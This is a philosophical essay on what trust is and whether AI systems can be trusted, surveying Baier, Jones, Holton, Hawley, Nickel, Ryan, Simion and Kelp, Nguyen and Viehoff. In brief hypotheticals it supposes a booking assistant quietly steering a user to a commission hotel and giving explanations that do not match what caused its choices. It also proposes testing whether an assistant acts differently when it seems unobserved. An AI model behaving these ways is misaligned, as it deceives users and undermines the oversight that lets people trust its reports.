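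Kirton argues that how open we are to betrayal depends on our attachment to people, not on how far we trust them. A man may feel deeply betrayed when a brother he stopped trusting years ago lies to him, but only irritated when a plumber he trusted completely fails to turn up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Paul Faulkner's more permissive view, which allows two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the other person will come through, and the trustor is only disappointed if they don't. Only affective trust leaves her open to betrayal. In this kind, she also thinks that the other person *ought* to prove dependable and will do so for that reason.

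Even philosophers who accept the betrayal test disagree about why the neighbor's lapse is a betrayal and Kant's would not have been.

### Goodwill

Baier argues that a person who trusts someone depends on that person's goodwill toward her. She imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. People may keep buying there because they have no choice, and count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They rely on the poisoners' fear but don't trust the poisoners. They may also count on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits and, in addition, trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't cut into those profits. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill.

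Goodwill matters because nobody can list in advance everything that looking after something involves. Baier describes trust as letting others take care of something one values, with some discretion about how they do it. Even a child sent to mail a letter may need discretion. If the mailbox is sealed, as mailboxes in Washington were on Inauguration Day, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. Discretion has limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. People who mean harm can also use discretion as an excuse. A neighbor who goes through the traveler's desk can say that he was looking for the vet's number.

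Karen Jones developed the goodwill view in 1996, describing trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the person will be moved to act by the thought that we are counting on her. The optimism is more a feeling than a belief, and it affects how the trustor interprets events. A traveler who trusts her neighbor will suppose that his phone is dead if he doesn't answer a message. Baier, in her later Tanner Lectures, also held that trust involves feeling, along with belief and will. She thought people notice the feeling most when it is missing, as when they walk from a friendly neighborhood into a tense one.

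However, a person can remain optimistic about someone they no longer trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts. The lender may hope, and even feel optimistic, that this time will be different, although he stopped trusting the borrower years ago.

Richard Holton challenges Baier more directly with the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money but does not trust her. Relying on someone's goodwill is therefore not enough for trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zac Cogley responds by adding that the trustor must believe the other person *owes* her goodwill. The trickster does not believe his victim owes him this.

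People also sometimes don't want to be trusted. If an acquaintance counts on a man for a lift to the airport, he may well object to being counted on, though he doesn't mind her thinking him kind. A theory based only on goodwill doesn't account for this, which is why Jones added the expectation that being counted on will move the trustee.

The opposite doubt is that people can trust strangers without expecting any goodwill from them. A tourist who asks a passerby for directions trusts him to tell the truth or admit that he doesn't know the way, even though the passerby may be in a foul mood and care nothing for tourists. Baier replies that the goodwill can be minimal. She describes a reader who enters a lonely part of a library and trusts the few people there to leave her alone. The reader would be grateful to a stranger who shoved her out of the way of falling books, but indignant at one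 who seized her from behind to teach her to be more careful. Baier concludes that the reader has trusted the people there with the "care" of her autonomy, in a very weak sense of care. But goodwill this weak is hard to distinguish from ordinary decency, which a person can have without any feeling for the reader.

Jones eventually gave up the goodwill view, including her own version of it. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article she published in 2012, she argues that the view fails on either reading of "goodwill". If goodwill means friendly feeling, the view excludes too many trustworthy people, since someone in a bad mood can be unfriendly to everyone and still do what others are counting on her to do. If goodwill also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, the term becomes a catch-all for any positive motive, including motives that have nothing to do with the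 trustor.

### Readiness to feel betrayed

Holton's own account, published in 1994, leaves the trustee's motives open. It draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between the participant stance, in which we treat others as people we can resent, thank or forgive, and the objective stance, in which we treat them as something to manage or predict. For Holton, to trust someone to do something is to rely on her to do it and to take the participant stance toward that reliance, ready to feel betrayed if she fails and grateful if she does it. On this account, the trickster relies on his victim without trusting her, because he would be frustrated if she kept her money but could hardly think that she had betrayed him. The account also covers the tourist without requiring any theory of what motivates the passerby.

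The trouble is that this readiness belongs entirely to the trustor. Suppose one of Kant's neighbors relied on him and was ready to feel betrayed if he slept in. The neighbor would meet both conditions, but Kant would do him no wrong by sleeping in. Collin O'Neil makes this kind of objection in *Betraying Trust* by comparing trust to friendship. Friends are ready to feel betrayed by one another, but that doesn't explain why disloyalty between friends *is* a betrayal. The explanation has to include the obligations that friendship creates, and O'Neil argues that trust can also create an obligation of its own. Holton's defenders can reply that the participant stance has to be appropriate to the case, but they would then need to explain what makes it appropriate. The remaining accounts can all be read as attempts to do so.

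### Commitment

Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that trusting someone to do something means believing that they are committed to doing it and relying on them to follow through. In her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities, and a colleague eats what he leaves. She relies on him, but has no complaint if he brings less one day. Suppose instead that they enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says she is looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology, though his motives may be the same in both cases.

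Hawley came to this view partly by thinking about distrust. On her account, to distrust people is to believe they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. A colleague who never offered to share his lunch therefore deserves neither trust nor distrust about sharing it. Her account also explains why trust can be unwelcome. An acquaintance who expects a lift from someone may be treating him as having a commitment he never took on.

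Hawley's account of trustworthiness follows from this. Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, observes that philosophers typically define trustworthiness as reliability that comes from a specific motive, such as goodwill. Hawley instead holds, in *Trustworthiness*, a chapter of her 2019 book, that a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, whatever her motives for fulfilling them. This takes care in making new commitments as well as diligence in keeping existing ones. A neighbor who declines to look after the cat because he is away half the week is being trustworthy, while one who says yes to everybody is not. But nobody can stay trustworthy by refusing everything, because friendship and work commit people to taking on further commitments. In *How To Be Trustworthy* (2020), a short introduction to the book, Hawley adds that difficult circumstances can make it hard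 for even the best-intentioned people to be trustworthy. For example, a nurse whose hospital changes her shifts without notice can promise very little.

Hawley has to identify what commitment a stranger in a library has made. She allows commitments to be unspoken, and to come with a person's role or with social convention. That covers the stranger, but it invites the complaint that Jones made about goodwill, because the more kinds of thing count as commitments, the less the word explains. Young children pose another difficulty. Baier argues that infants trust their parents, so no account of trust should require concepts that an infant lacks, and a baby who accepts milk has no beliefs about anyone's commitments. Hawley could answer that babies have only a forerunner of trust, but Baier thinks the other forms of trust grow from infant trust.

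Kirton objects to Hawley's definition of distrust. A woman in a town with one garage may leave her car there while suspecting that the mechanic will skip the brakes. She relies on him to meet his commitment because she has to get to work, but she also distrusts him. Hawley's definition doesn't allow her to do both. A newcomer may be unsure about the mechanic without either trusting or distrusting him, and Kirton argues that "reliance plus" views leave no room for that attitude. He therefore separates two senses of trust, the activity of relying on someone and the state of feeling assured about them. Distrust is then the opposite of assurance, and the woman can rely on the mechanic without feeling assured about him.

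### Obligation and shared values

Philip Nickel's 2007 account is more openly moral. He holds that if one person trusts another to do something, she thinks he is obligated to do it and would consider blame appropriate if he failed without an excuse. This would explain why unwelcome trust is a burden, since it comes with a demand.

Critics object that theories of this kind bring too much morality into trust. Bank robbers, for example, trust their driver to wait outside, although he has no moral obligation to help with a robbery. Nickel replies that ascribing an obligation doesn't create one, and that people can ascribe one for entirely selfish reasons, so the robbers may hold the driver to a duty he does not have. This explains what the robbers think, but leaves it unclear whether the driver betrays them if he loses his nerve and goes home.

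Other philosophers, including Bernd Lahno, hold that trust involves an expectation of shared values, norms or interests. Their view responds to another problem with the goodwill account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this problem to Jones: we can expect someone to be reliably kind to us and still not trust him, because his kindness doesn't reflect the values that matter to us. For example, the neighbor might be fond of both the traveler and her cat, but feed the cat lentils all weekend because he believes that no creature should eat meat. He would be acting out of goodwill and feeding the cat, as he said he would.

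Lahno's view is more plausible if people have to share only the values that bear on the task. Requiring them to share values in general would be too strict, since a patient may trust a surgeon whose religion and politics he detests. The narrower view covers even Baier's example of soldiers who lay down their arms and trust their enemies not to fire on a white flag. The two sides share a norm about surrender, though they may agree on nothing else.

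### Taking "she is counting on me" as a reason

When Jones abandoned goodwill, she also changed her method. Philosophers had compared their intuitions about cases for decades without agreeing, so she asked what people need the concept of trust *for*. A farmer can build an embankment against a flood, but the river can't take into account that he is counting on it to stay within its banks. Share traders anticipate one another, but each acts for his own purposes. Human beings can also notice that someone is depending on them and act because of it. Jones thinks we have the words "trust" and "trustworthy" to pick out this ability and encourage it.

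*From Trust to Trustworthiness* therefore defines a person as trustworthy toward someone, in some area of life, if she is competent in that area and would treat the other person's counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason is hard to outweigh, but it can be outweighed. For example, a neighbor who misses a feeding because he had to rush his daughter to the hospital has an excuse.

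Jones uses fear to show what the definition rules out. Suppose the neighbor feeds the cat only because the traveler's brother has threatened him. He would stop if he learned that the brother had moved abroad, so he is responding to the threat. Friendship and professional conscientiousness meet the definition, because a good friend or doctor treats another person's dependence as a reason in itself. Jones grants that responding in this way shows some goodwill, but argues that the goodwill should not be treated as separate from the response. She thinks self-interest fails for much the same reason as fear, and so disagrees with Russell Hardin's view that a stake in the relationship is enough.

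Trustworthiness in this sense also takes some social skill, since a person has to notice when others are counting on her, and for what. She lets people down without realizing it if she never sees their dependence, and becomes a meddler if she sees it everywhere.

A clerk who keeps every commitment only because he fears dismissal is trustworthy for Hawley but not for Jones. Jones and Hawley also disagree about the man who refuses the airport lift. He has broken no commitment, so Hawley would find nothing untrustworthy in what he did. On Jones's definition, he is not trustworthy toward this acquaintance about lifts, since her counting on him doesn't move him much. That limited verdict is mild, because nobody is trustworthy toward everyone about everything, but it still seems odd to count it against him that he declined a burden someone else tried to put on him.

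### Why monitoring can end trust

If the traveler put a camera above the cat's bowl and checked it every few hours, many philosophers would say she no longer trusted her neighbor, even though she still relied on him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example, in which someone trusts another person to drive straight home after work and then secretly follows the car the whole way.

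Entrusting something to someone, in Baier's sense, means leaving them some discretion. If the traveler phones the neighbor whenever he reaches for the wrong tin, she leaves him nothing to decide, and so has not entrusted the cat to him. Monitoring can also change the motive she relies on. A neighbor who knows about the camera may feed the cat to avoid an argument, and she is then depending on his wish not to get caught. Checking on someone can also be insulting, and people sometimes refrain from it out of respect.

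On one reading of Baier, trust can survive some vigilance, but not the loss of all discretion or complete dependence on the other person's fear. She describes a husband who entrusts his wife with the care of their children and watches her more closely as her power grows. Baier thinks he can sensibly go on trusting her while he watches, and that he has to trust her as long as he leaves her any discretion. His trust turns into mere reliance once he concludes that only the fear of punishment keeps her dutiful. If he is sensible, he will then reduce her discretion to almost nothing.

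Baier doesn't claim that such a marriage is good. She proposes a moral test in which trust is decent only if it would survive each party learning what the other relies on. Trust usually survives this if it rests on someone's love or professional pride, but not if it rests on their fear or gullibility. Yet Baier advises against applying the test unless there is already some distrust, because trust is "a fragile plant" that may not endure an inspection of its roots.

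Some precautions are compatible with trust. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance limits the cost of a crash without restricting or spying on the driver.

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust conflicts only in part with the philosophers' argument that monitoring ends trust. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not the trustor is able to monitor the other party, while the philosophers' argument is about actually monitoring. A traveler who owns a camera and leaves it in a drawer can trust her neighbor on either view. If she would never have gone to Lisbon without the camera running, she doesn't trust him on either view. The views differ if she watches the camera but would have left just as readily without it, perhaps because she misses the cat. On Mayer and colleagues' definition, she trusts her neighbor. The claim that monitoring ends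 trust is wrong here unless it takes her reasons for watching into account.

### Trusting people in order to make them trustworthy

Some parents leave their teenage children in charge of the house for a weekend, believing the children may well abuse the privilege but hoping that being trusted will, in time, make them more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it is a hard case because the parents don't expect the children to do what they are trusted to do.

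This case fits Baier's definition badly, since she describes ill will or indifference as possible "but not expected", and these parents half expect a party. It also fits poorly with Jones's early view, which requires optimism. It fits Hawley's account better, because the parents need to believe only that the children have made a commitment not to have a party, not that they will keep it. It fits Nickel's too, since treating the children as people with obligations is plausibly the point. Holton's account allowed for such cases from the start. He thought that people can decide to trust without first believing, as a student in a drama class does when she shuts her eyes and lets herself fall so that her classmates can catch her.

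The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when therapeutic trust fails, the result is likely to be disappointment rather than betrayal. If so, either therapeutic trust isn't really trust or the betrayal test has exceptions. But many parents who came home to a wrecked living room would feel betrayed, whatever they had told themselves before they left.

Jones's later work offers a way to describe the case without settling that question. She compares trust to fear, which fits its object when the object is dangerous. Trust fits its object when the person is trustworthy, but whether it is *justified* can also depend on its consequences. The parents' trust may therefore be a good idea even if it does not fit their children as they are now. But if the parents lock up the liquor and ask a neighbor to knock at midnight, it is no longer clear that they are relying on the children at all.

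### What each view requires of a trustee

On every one of these views, trust is well placed only if the trustee is competent at the task. The further requirements differ:

- For Baier, the trustee must have goodwill toward the trustor, at least enough to look after what she has entrusted and not harm it, and must use any discretion accordingly.
- For Jones in 1996, the trustee must have goodwill and must also be favorably moved by the thought that the trustor is counting on them.
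- For Holton, the trustee must be someone toward whom it makes sense to feel betrayed or grateful. No particular motive is necessary.
- For Hawley, the trustee must be able to have commitments, spoken or unspoken, and must fulfill them, from whatever motive.
- For Nickel, the trustee must be capable of having an obligation to do the thing, and of deserving blame for failing to do it without an excuse.
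- For Lahno, the trustee must share the values, norms or interests that matter to the trustor in this case, and act on them.
- For Jones in 2012, the trustee must be able to recognize that the trustor is counting on them, and for what, and must treat this as a compelling reason to act.

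## Can an AI system be trusted in the moral sense?

Critics of "trustworthy AI" say that people who talk of trusting AI systems make a category mistake, which means they apply a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. If a neighbor forgets to feed the traveler's cat, he can explain himself, and she can reasonably hold it against him if he doesn't. If her AI assistant books the wrong Saturday, she can send it an angry message too, and it will probably reply with a polite apology, but these critics think she would be confused if she took that for a real apology.

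### The case against

In 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organizations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts trust in the organizations but rejects trust in the technology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trust differs from reliance because a party we trust can betray us, whereas a party we only rely on can at most disappoint us.
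2. A party can betray us only if it is capable of goodwill toward us, or if others can hold it responsible for meeting its obligations.
3. AI systems have no feelings, and so no goodwill, and nobody can sensibly hold them responsible.
4. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Ryan grants that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it, as passengers in a self-driving car are. Risk-assessment views of trust require nothing more. Ryan thinks these views describe only reliance, and he illustrates this with the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behavior, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. The example mainly persuades people who already accept the moral account, since the employees' reliance on him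 would count as trust on the strategic account.

The third premise has two parts, one about feelings and one about responsibility. Ryan argues that developers may program a machine to imitate emotional reactions, but nothing matters to the machine, so it cannot care that someone is counting on it. He discusses responsibility through Herman Tavani's story of a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light while Tavani's wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its programming left it no choice.

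Like Duenser and Douglas, Ryan worries that companies will escape blame for what their AI systems do. Some theorists argue that it is unfair to blame designers for what a learning machine does, since they don't fully control it. Ryan replies that a carmaker cannot avoid responsibility for a crash by saying that the car made its own decisions. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it doesn't show that machines could never be responsible too. A hospital is responsible for its surgeons' mistakes, but that doesn't relieve the surgeons of responsibility.

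He limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks, partly because he considered general AI speculative in 2020. An assistant that plans trips, writes letters and fixes code is much broader than the systems he had in mind. This breadth weakens arguments from rigid programming, such as Tavani's, but not the argument about feelings, since a system could have a wide range of abilities and feel nothing.

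Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion about medicine. He contrasts a thief, who merely relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, with a patient, who trusts his doctor of fifteen years to help with a new pain. Hatherley quotes Russell Hardin, who said he would not, in the usual sense, trust an automaton even if someone had programmed it to serve his interests. Hardin excludes the machine even though he asks less of a trustee than most philosophers do.

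Hatherley's other argument is that if an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, not the system. He therefore recommends speaking of "reliable AI" instead. He also predicts that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust. How much patients lose by this depends on how much is left for the doctor to decide. Hatherley says that patients would still be trusting the doctor if the AI system were one more tool, like a stethoscope.

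Ryan's and Hatherley's arguments leave open the possibility of trusting something artificial. Both use Karen Jones's 1996 account, which holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Jones used a broad sense of having a will, which included firms and government bodies. Her wording leaves room for an AI system that is an agent with a will of its own, but Ryan and Hatherley deny that today's systems are agents of this kind.

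Some sociologists similarly argue that trusting a robot is a category mistake. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, observe that trust between people is mutual and gives each side claims on the other. It would be strange to tell a robot to treat you the way you deserve. They also hold that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. This is too strict, because the neighbor who forgot the cat betrayed trust without meaning any harm. They nevertheless suggest that researchers who study robots use a broader notion of trust, as a way of engaging with a situation before reflecting on it.

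### Trust as not asking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that to trust something fully is to rely on it without questioning it. On this view, an experienced climber who does not think about her rope while she climbs fully trusts it. A novice who keeps testing the same rope and telling himself that it will hold does not, even though he also relies on it with his life.

For Nguyen, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. People with this attitude are disposed to accept at once that the thing will do its job, and further disposed to brush aside doubts about this, though serious evidence can still make them doubt it. Nguyen supports the account with his own experience of losing trust in other drivers after a head-on collision. He still relied on them every time he drove and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no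 longer stop worrying about them.

Nguyen's argument starts from the way people react when objects fail. Earthquake survivors write that the ground betrayed them, which is stronger than saying it disappointed them. Nguyen takes such reactions as a sign of trust. He thinks the survivors had made the ground part of how they act, much as people do with their own hands or memory, and that people can do this with things that have no mind. On this view, people can trust objects, including AI systems. The traveler who closes her laptop and thinks about the wedding trusts her assistant in this sense. If she reopened the laptop every ten minutes to check the booking, she would only be relying on the assistant.

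The inference from a sharp reaction to trust is weak. An earthquake survivor may feel terror and shock without blaming the ground. Nguyen accepts much of this. He says he is not trying to make objects targets of moral criticism, and he offers his account as one form of trust alongside the older ones. Ryan could therefore agree with nearly everything Nguyen says about ropes and still deny that anyone can trust an AI system in the moral sense.

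The account also has the odd consequence, noted by Viehoff (2023) in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, that Kant's neighbors would count as trusting him once they stopped checking whether he was on time. And a person can have an unquestioning attitude toward a frayed rope as easily as toward a sound one, so the account describes the trustor but not what would make a trustee worthy of her trust.

Mark Coeckelbergh's earlier idea of "quasi trust" is closer to the moral account. As Ryan reports it, Coeckelbergh concedes that artifacts don't meet the strict criteria for trust. But he argues that they can appear to people as something like another person, and that this is enough for a kind of trust because the trustor's view of the machine matters more than its real capacities. Ryan replies that this trust is misplaced and misleads people about what AI systems are. But people who misplace their trust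 in an AI system still trust it, so the remaining dispute is about whether any system could deserve that trust.

Mariarosaria Taddeo made another early proposal, "e-trust", for relationships that involve artificial agents. It challenges the moral account less, because her agents have no emotions or psychological attitudes. Viehoff suggests that accounts like hers describe a separate phenomenon and give it a separate name.

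In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) argues that machines have some of the intent that critics say they lack. He proposes that AI systems have *derived* intentionality, meaning that their states are about things in the world because people designed and used them for a purpose. Chen anticipates the objection that the intent then belongs to the designers. If the traveler's assistant gets its purposes from a vendor that wants commissions, she has a reason to be more careful.

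### Obligations without motives

Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. But a washing machine that floods the kitchen has malfunctioned, and the sun cannot malfunction, because it isn't for anything. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, build a theory of trustworthiness on this difference. It has four premises:

1. To be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations.
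2. A thing with a function ought to work in certain ways.
3. What a thing ought to do because of its function is one of its obligations.
4. AI systems have functions.

An AI system is then more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to perform its function in the way it is supposed to, and it doesn't need goodwill to do so. Functions can come from a design or from a history of success. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept our ancestors alive, which helps explain why hearts still exist.

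Simion and Kelp considered using Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness instead, which is based on commitments, and treating the design plan as the source of an AI system's commitments. They rejected this because a system can follow a bad design plan perfectly. If a design flaw makes a cancer detector miss the most common tumors, the detector still works exactly as planned and keeps all its "commitments", yet nobody would call it as trustworthy as a detector that finds them. A self-driving car that never drove anywhere would also break no commitments, but passengers could hardly call it trustworthy.

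Critics of the theory should attack the third premise. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) are not convinced that a tool can have the kind of commitments and obligations that would ground trustworthiness. They raise the objection only in a footnote, but it is easy to expand. A kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils. If it doesn't, the kettle is faulty, but it has not done anything wrong, and it owed nobody anything. "Ought" can refer to how a thing should work or to what one party owes another, and the argument needs the second meaning.

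In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) answer a similar doubt with the example of a satellite navigation device that nobody installs in a car. The device guides no one, but it has not failed in its obligations, because these apply only when a device is functioning normally in normal conditions. This clarifies when functional norms apply but does not explain why they are obligations.

In Hawley's example, people can predict that a colleague will bring too much lunch without being entitled to expect it of him. If betrayal means failing to do what others are entitled to expect, then AI systems can betray people, because an AI system's function makes some expectations legitimate. Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-kept car and distrust a neighbor's wreck, and that a theory should not call them all mistaken without good reason.

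They also argue that a good theory should allow trust in diagnostic systems, because patients may refuse to rely on a system they don't trust, even when it detects some cancers better than doctors do. This is a reason to want patients to accept the systems, but it doesn't show that the systems meet a moral standard. Good evidence of reliability might persuade patients just as well.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, finds their account promising for cancer detectors but hard to extend beyond them. His example is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly by spreading conspiracy theories, and the account would then seem to imply that it is highly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that their account implies only that it would be trustworthy *when it comes to keeping people watching*.

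That is consistent, but it gives users little comfort. If a vendor built the booking assistant to sell rooms, the assistant is doing its job when it steers the traveler to the commission hotel. She can trust it to sell rooms, but she wanted to know whether she could trust it to look after her trip. One way to repair the theory is to base an AI system's obligations on its role among people instead of its maker's purpose. The assistant would then owe her what a travel agent owes a client. However, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that nobody has settled what role AI systems play in a conversation, which leaves the norms for them unclear. The assistant could be more like a travel agent or more like a shop clerk, who is allowed to recommend the house brand.

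### Trusting the people behind the machine

Ryan proposes instead that we trust people and rely on machines. Bidders on eBay rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related items, and they trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud. Song (2023) builds on this idea in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, arguing that the whole network of people and technology around an AI system deserves trust if the technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy.

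The argument for this view is that only people and their organizations have the goodwill and responsibility that trust requires. There are always people behind an AI system, so they are the ones to trust. It also means complaints go to someone who can act on them. A vendor can refund the forty euros a night, and its managers can feel ashamed of having charged it.

But a user who trusts the maker often still doesn't know whether to trust the system. Nguyen points out that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope and does not care about the manufacturer's goodwill. He adds that many machine-learning systems have grown beyond their makers' ability to understand or control them. A vendor may sincerely want the traveler to get to Lisbon but have little idea what its assistant will do when the airline changes its website. Song's rule covers this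 by requiring reliable technology, but then much of the traveler's worry concerns reliance, and her trust in the vendor matters less than the theory suggests.

Kelp and Simion also object that a network can treat some group unjustly even if every person in it means well and every machine in it works. Under Song's rule, people should trust such a network.

The philosopher Philip Nickel proposes separating what we trust from whom we blame when it fails. On his 2022 account, as Viehoff describes it, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system if she gives it discretion over something valuable and expects it to do what it should. If it fails, she blames its designers. Viehoff objects that if the designers are the ones who betray her, they should also be the ones she trusts. But people can give discretion to one party and blame another. A farmer may let a trained dog decide how to bring in the sheep and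 complain to the trainer when the dog does it badly. The example doesn't settle whether the farmer trusts the dog or the trainer, because that depends on whether trust goes with discretion or with blame.

Whether to trust an AI system may depend on who uses it rather than who built it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate customers' risk of illness and set their premiums. Independent agencies have certified the system in every way they can. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk, and no improvement to the software would change that.

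### When the system makes promises

Ryan and Hatherley wrote before people could easily get a machine to promise something in ordinary language and explain itself afterward. For example, the assistant might tell the traveler that it will mention any commission before it books, and later give her its reasons for choosing a hotel. This ability matters most on Hawley's account, which requires commitments but no particular motive.

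Producing the words of a promise or an explanation is not enough to make an AI system trustworthy in the moral sense. A recorded announcement that the next train will arrive in four minutes commits the railway, if anyone, and not the loudspeaker. An AI assistant can do more than a recording, since it can fit a promise to a user's request or decline to make one. But a promise needs someone to keep it, and if the user returns the next day and the assistant has no record of the conversation, it is hard to say what is still bound by the promise. The assistant can also answer for a choice by explaining it only if the explanation describes what really produced the choice.

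I think most followers of Hawley would find it most natural to say that the vendor makes the commitment through the assistant, as a company does through a clerk. But when a clerk lies to a customer, the clerk does wrong as well as the company. The assistant would be a trustee in its own right only if it also did a separate wrong when it broke its word, and the argument so far gives no reason to think it does.

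Teams of AI agents make it even harder to say who made a promise. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes systems in which each agent passes its work to the next with little checking of what it means. If the traveler's assistant passed her booking to other agents like this, keeping its promise would depend on agents that might never have been told about the promise. The paper treats trust as a judgment about whether relying on another actor is warranted, which Hatherley would call reliance.

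Nejati-Mehr and colleagues come closest to addressing whether it is appropriate to trust language models. They define an act as honest toward someone if it gives her good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in their shared activity, so keeping a promise can be honest, as can telling the truth. They follow Hawley on what trust is and also hold that trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person. It follows that a system can be honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person.

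They take no position on whether any AI system could be a person, so their conclusion is conditional. They apply it to two approaches to AI safety. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discusses Claude as if it were a person, so Anthropic can consistently aim to make it honest. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is supposed to be safe because it has no agency, so its safety cannot also depend on its honesty. Bengio would do better to argue that it is reliable, like a calculator. They add that if Simion and Kelp were right about tools, the concept of honesty would apply to Bengio's system after all.

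This is a useful test of whether a developer's claims are consistent, but it cannot show that anyone should trust Claude. A company might mistakenly treat its product as a person, as Nejati-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge. Richard Holton's account has the same problem, since treating someone as open to blame doesn't make the blame fair.

### What the word is for

Viehoff suggests asking which concept of trust would be best to have, much as astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, leaving Pluto out, because they thought the new definition would explain more. He argues that a good concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of how they feel when trust fails, and leave room for distrust. He finds that concepts limited to agents and concepts that include objects both meet these tests reasonably well, and that either would work if everybody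 used the same one and knew which it was.

People may confuse these concepts of trust, saying that they trust an AI system and then, without noticing, crediting it with the goodwill they expect of a friend. This restates Ryan's worry as a confusion of concepts. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* comes close to this confusion when it describes trust in AI as a form of moral engagement, on the grounds that people assume AI systems will meet ethical standards. People can assume this whether or not the systems take part in the engagement.

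Viehoff thinks there are two ways to remove the confusion. People could stop applying the word "trust" to machines, or they could learn to use it without assuming goodwill. He leans toward the second because people can distrust only the kind of thing they could also trust, a point earlier writers had overlooked. If trust in AI is a category mistake, then so is distrust, and all a worried user can do is decline to rely on the system. Viehoff believes distrust, with its anger and suspicion, is useful when large companies more or less force people to use technology they don't understand. Designers can also learn from it what standard the public expects them to meet. He guesses that these benefits outweigh the danger of making people gullible, but he leaves the choice open.

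Ryan could reply that the angry user should distrust the company, as the insurer's customer does. This reply works well when she knows which company to be angry with. A traveler who doesn't know whether the vendor, the hotel or a booking platform arranged the commission may find it more practical to distrust the assistant.

### Which disputes could facts settle?

Whether AI systems have intent is partly a factual question. Jones's later account depends on whether a trustee treats someone's dependence as a reason to act, and researchers could test for something like this. They could give an assistant the same booking task twice, tell it in only one case that the traveler is counting on it to get her to a wedding, and see whether it takes more care in that case when nobody seems to be checking. Ryan would not accept a positive result as goodwill, because he already grants that machines can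 imitate caring. His premise is about conscious feeling, and behavior alone won't show whether a machine has it.

Part of commitment can also be tested. Researchers can check whether an assistant's promises affect what it does a week later, especially when it would benefit from breaking them, whether its explanations match the causes of its choices, and whether criticism changes its behavior permanently. The results would matter a great deal to users, but someone who thinks that answering for a failure requires being able to deserve blame could accept them all and still consider the assistant only reliable. Experiments on AI systems won't settle the argument over functions either, because both sides can agree on exactly how a cancer detector works and still disagree about whether it has obligations.

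The dispute over calling AI systems "trustworthy" depends on how people understand the word. Viehoff cites research in which people willing to judge whether AI agents were trustworthy were no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. This counts against Ryan's fear that the word causes confusion. A more direct test would be to describe the same travel assistant as "trustworthy" to some travelers and "reliable" to others, then count how many in each group check the dates before they pay.

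## What does it mean to trust others not to be hostile?

A woman crossing a city depends on hundreds of people who have promised her nothing and feel no particular goodwill toward her. She needs drivers to stop at red lights and other bus passengers to leave her bag alone. Social scientists want to explain why she is willing to go out among these people, and most versions of the moral account require too much of a trustee to help. On the non-hostile-conduct account, she trusts them if she expects them to cooperate, or at least to do her no harm. According to *The experience of trust* (Barbalet, 2019), trust became an established theme in sociology only in the 1980s, encouraged by the work of Niklas Luhmann and Bernard Barber.

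### Beneficial, or at least not detrimental

Diego Gambetta, who edited a 1988 collection of essays on trust, gave the account its best-known wording. He defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that someone will act in a certain way (quoted in Bauer, 2014, *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*). According to Gambetta, to call someone trustworthy is to say that cooperating with them is worth considering, because they are likely enough to do something "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us".

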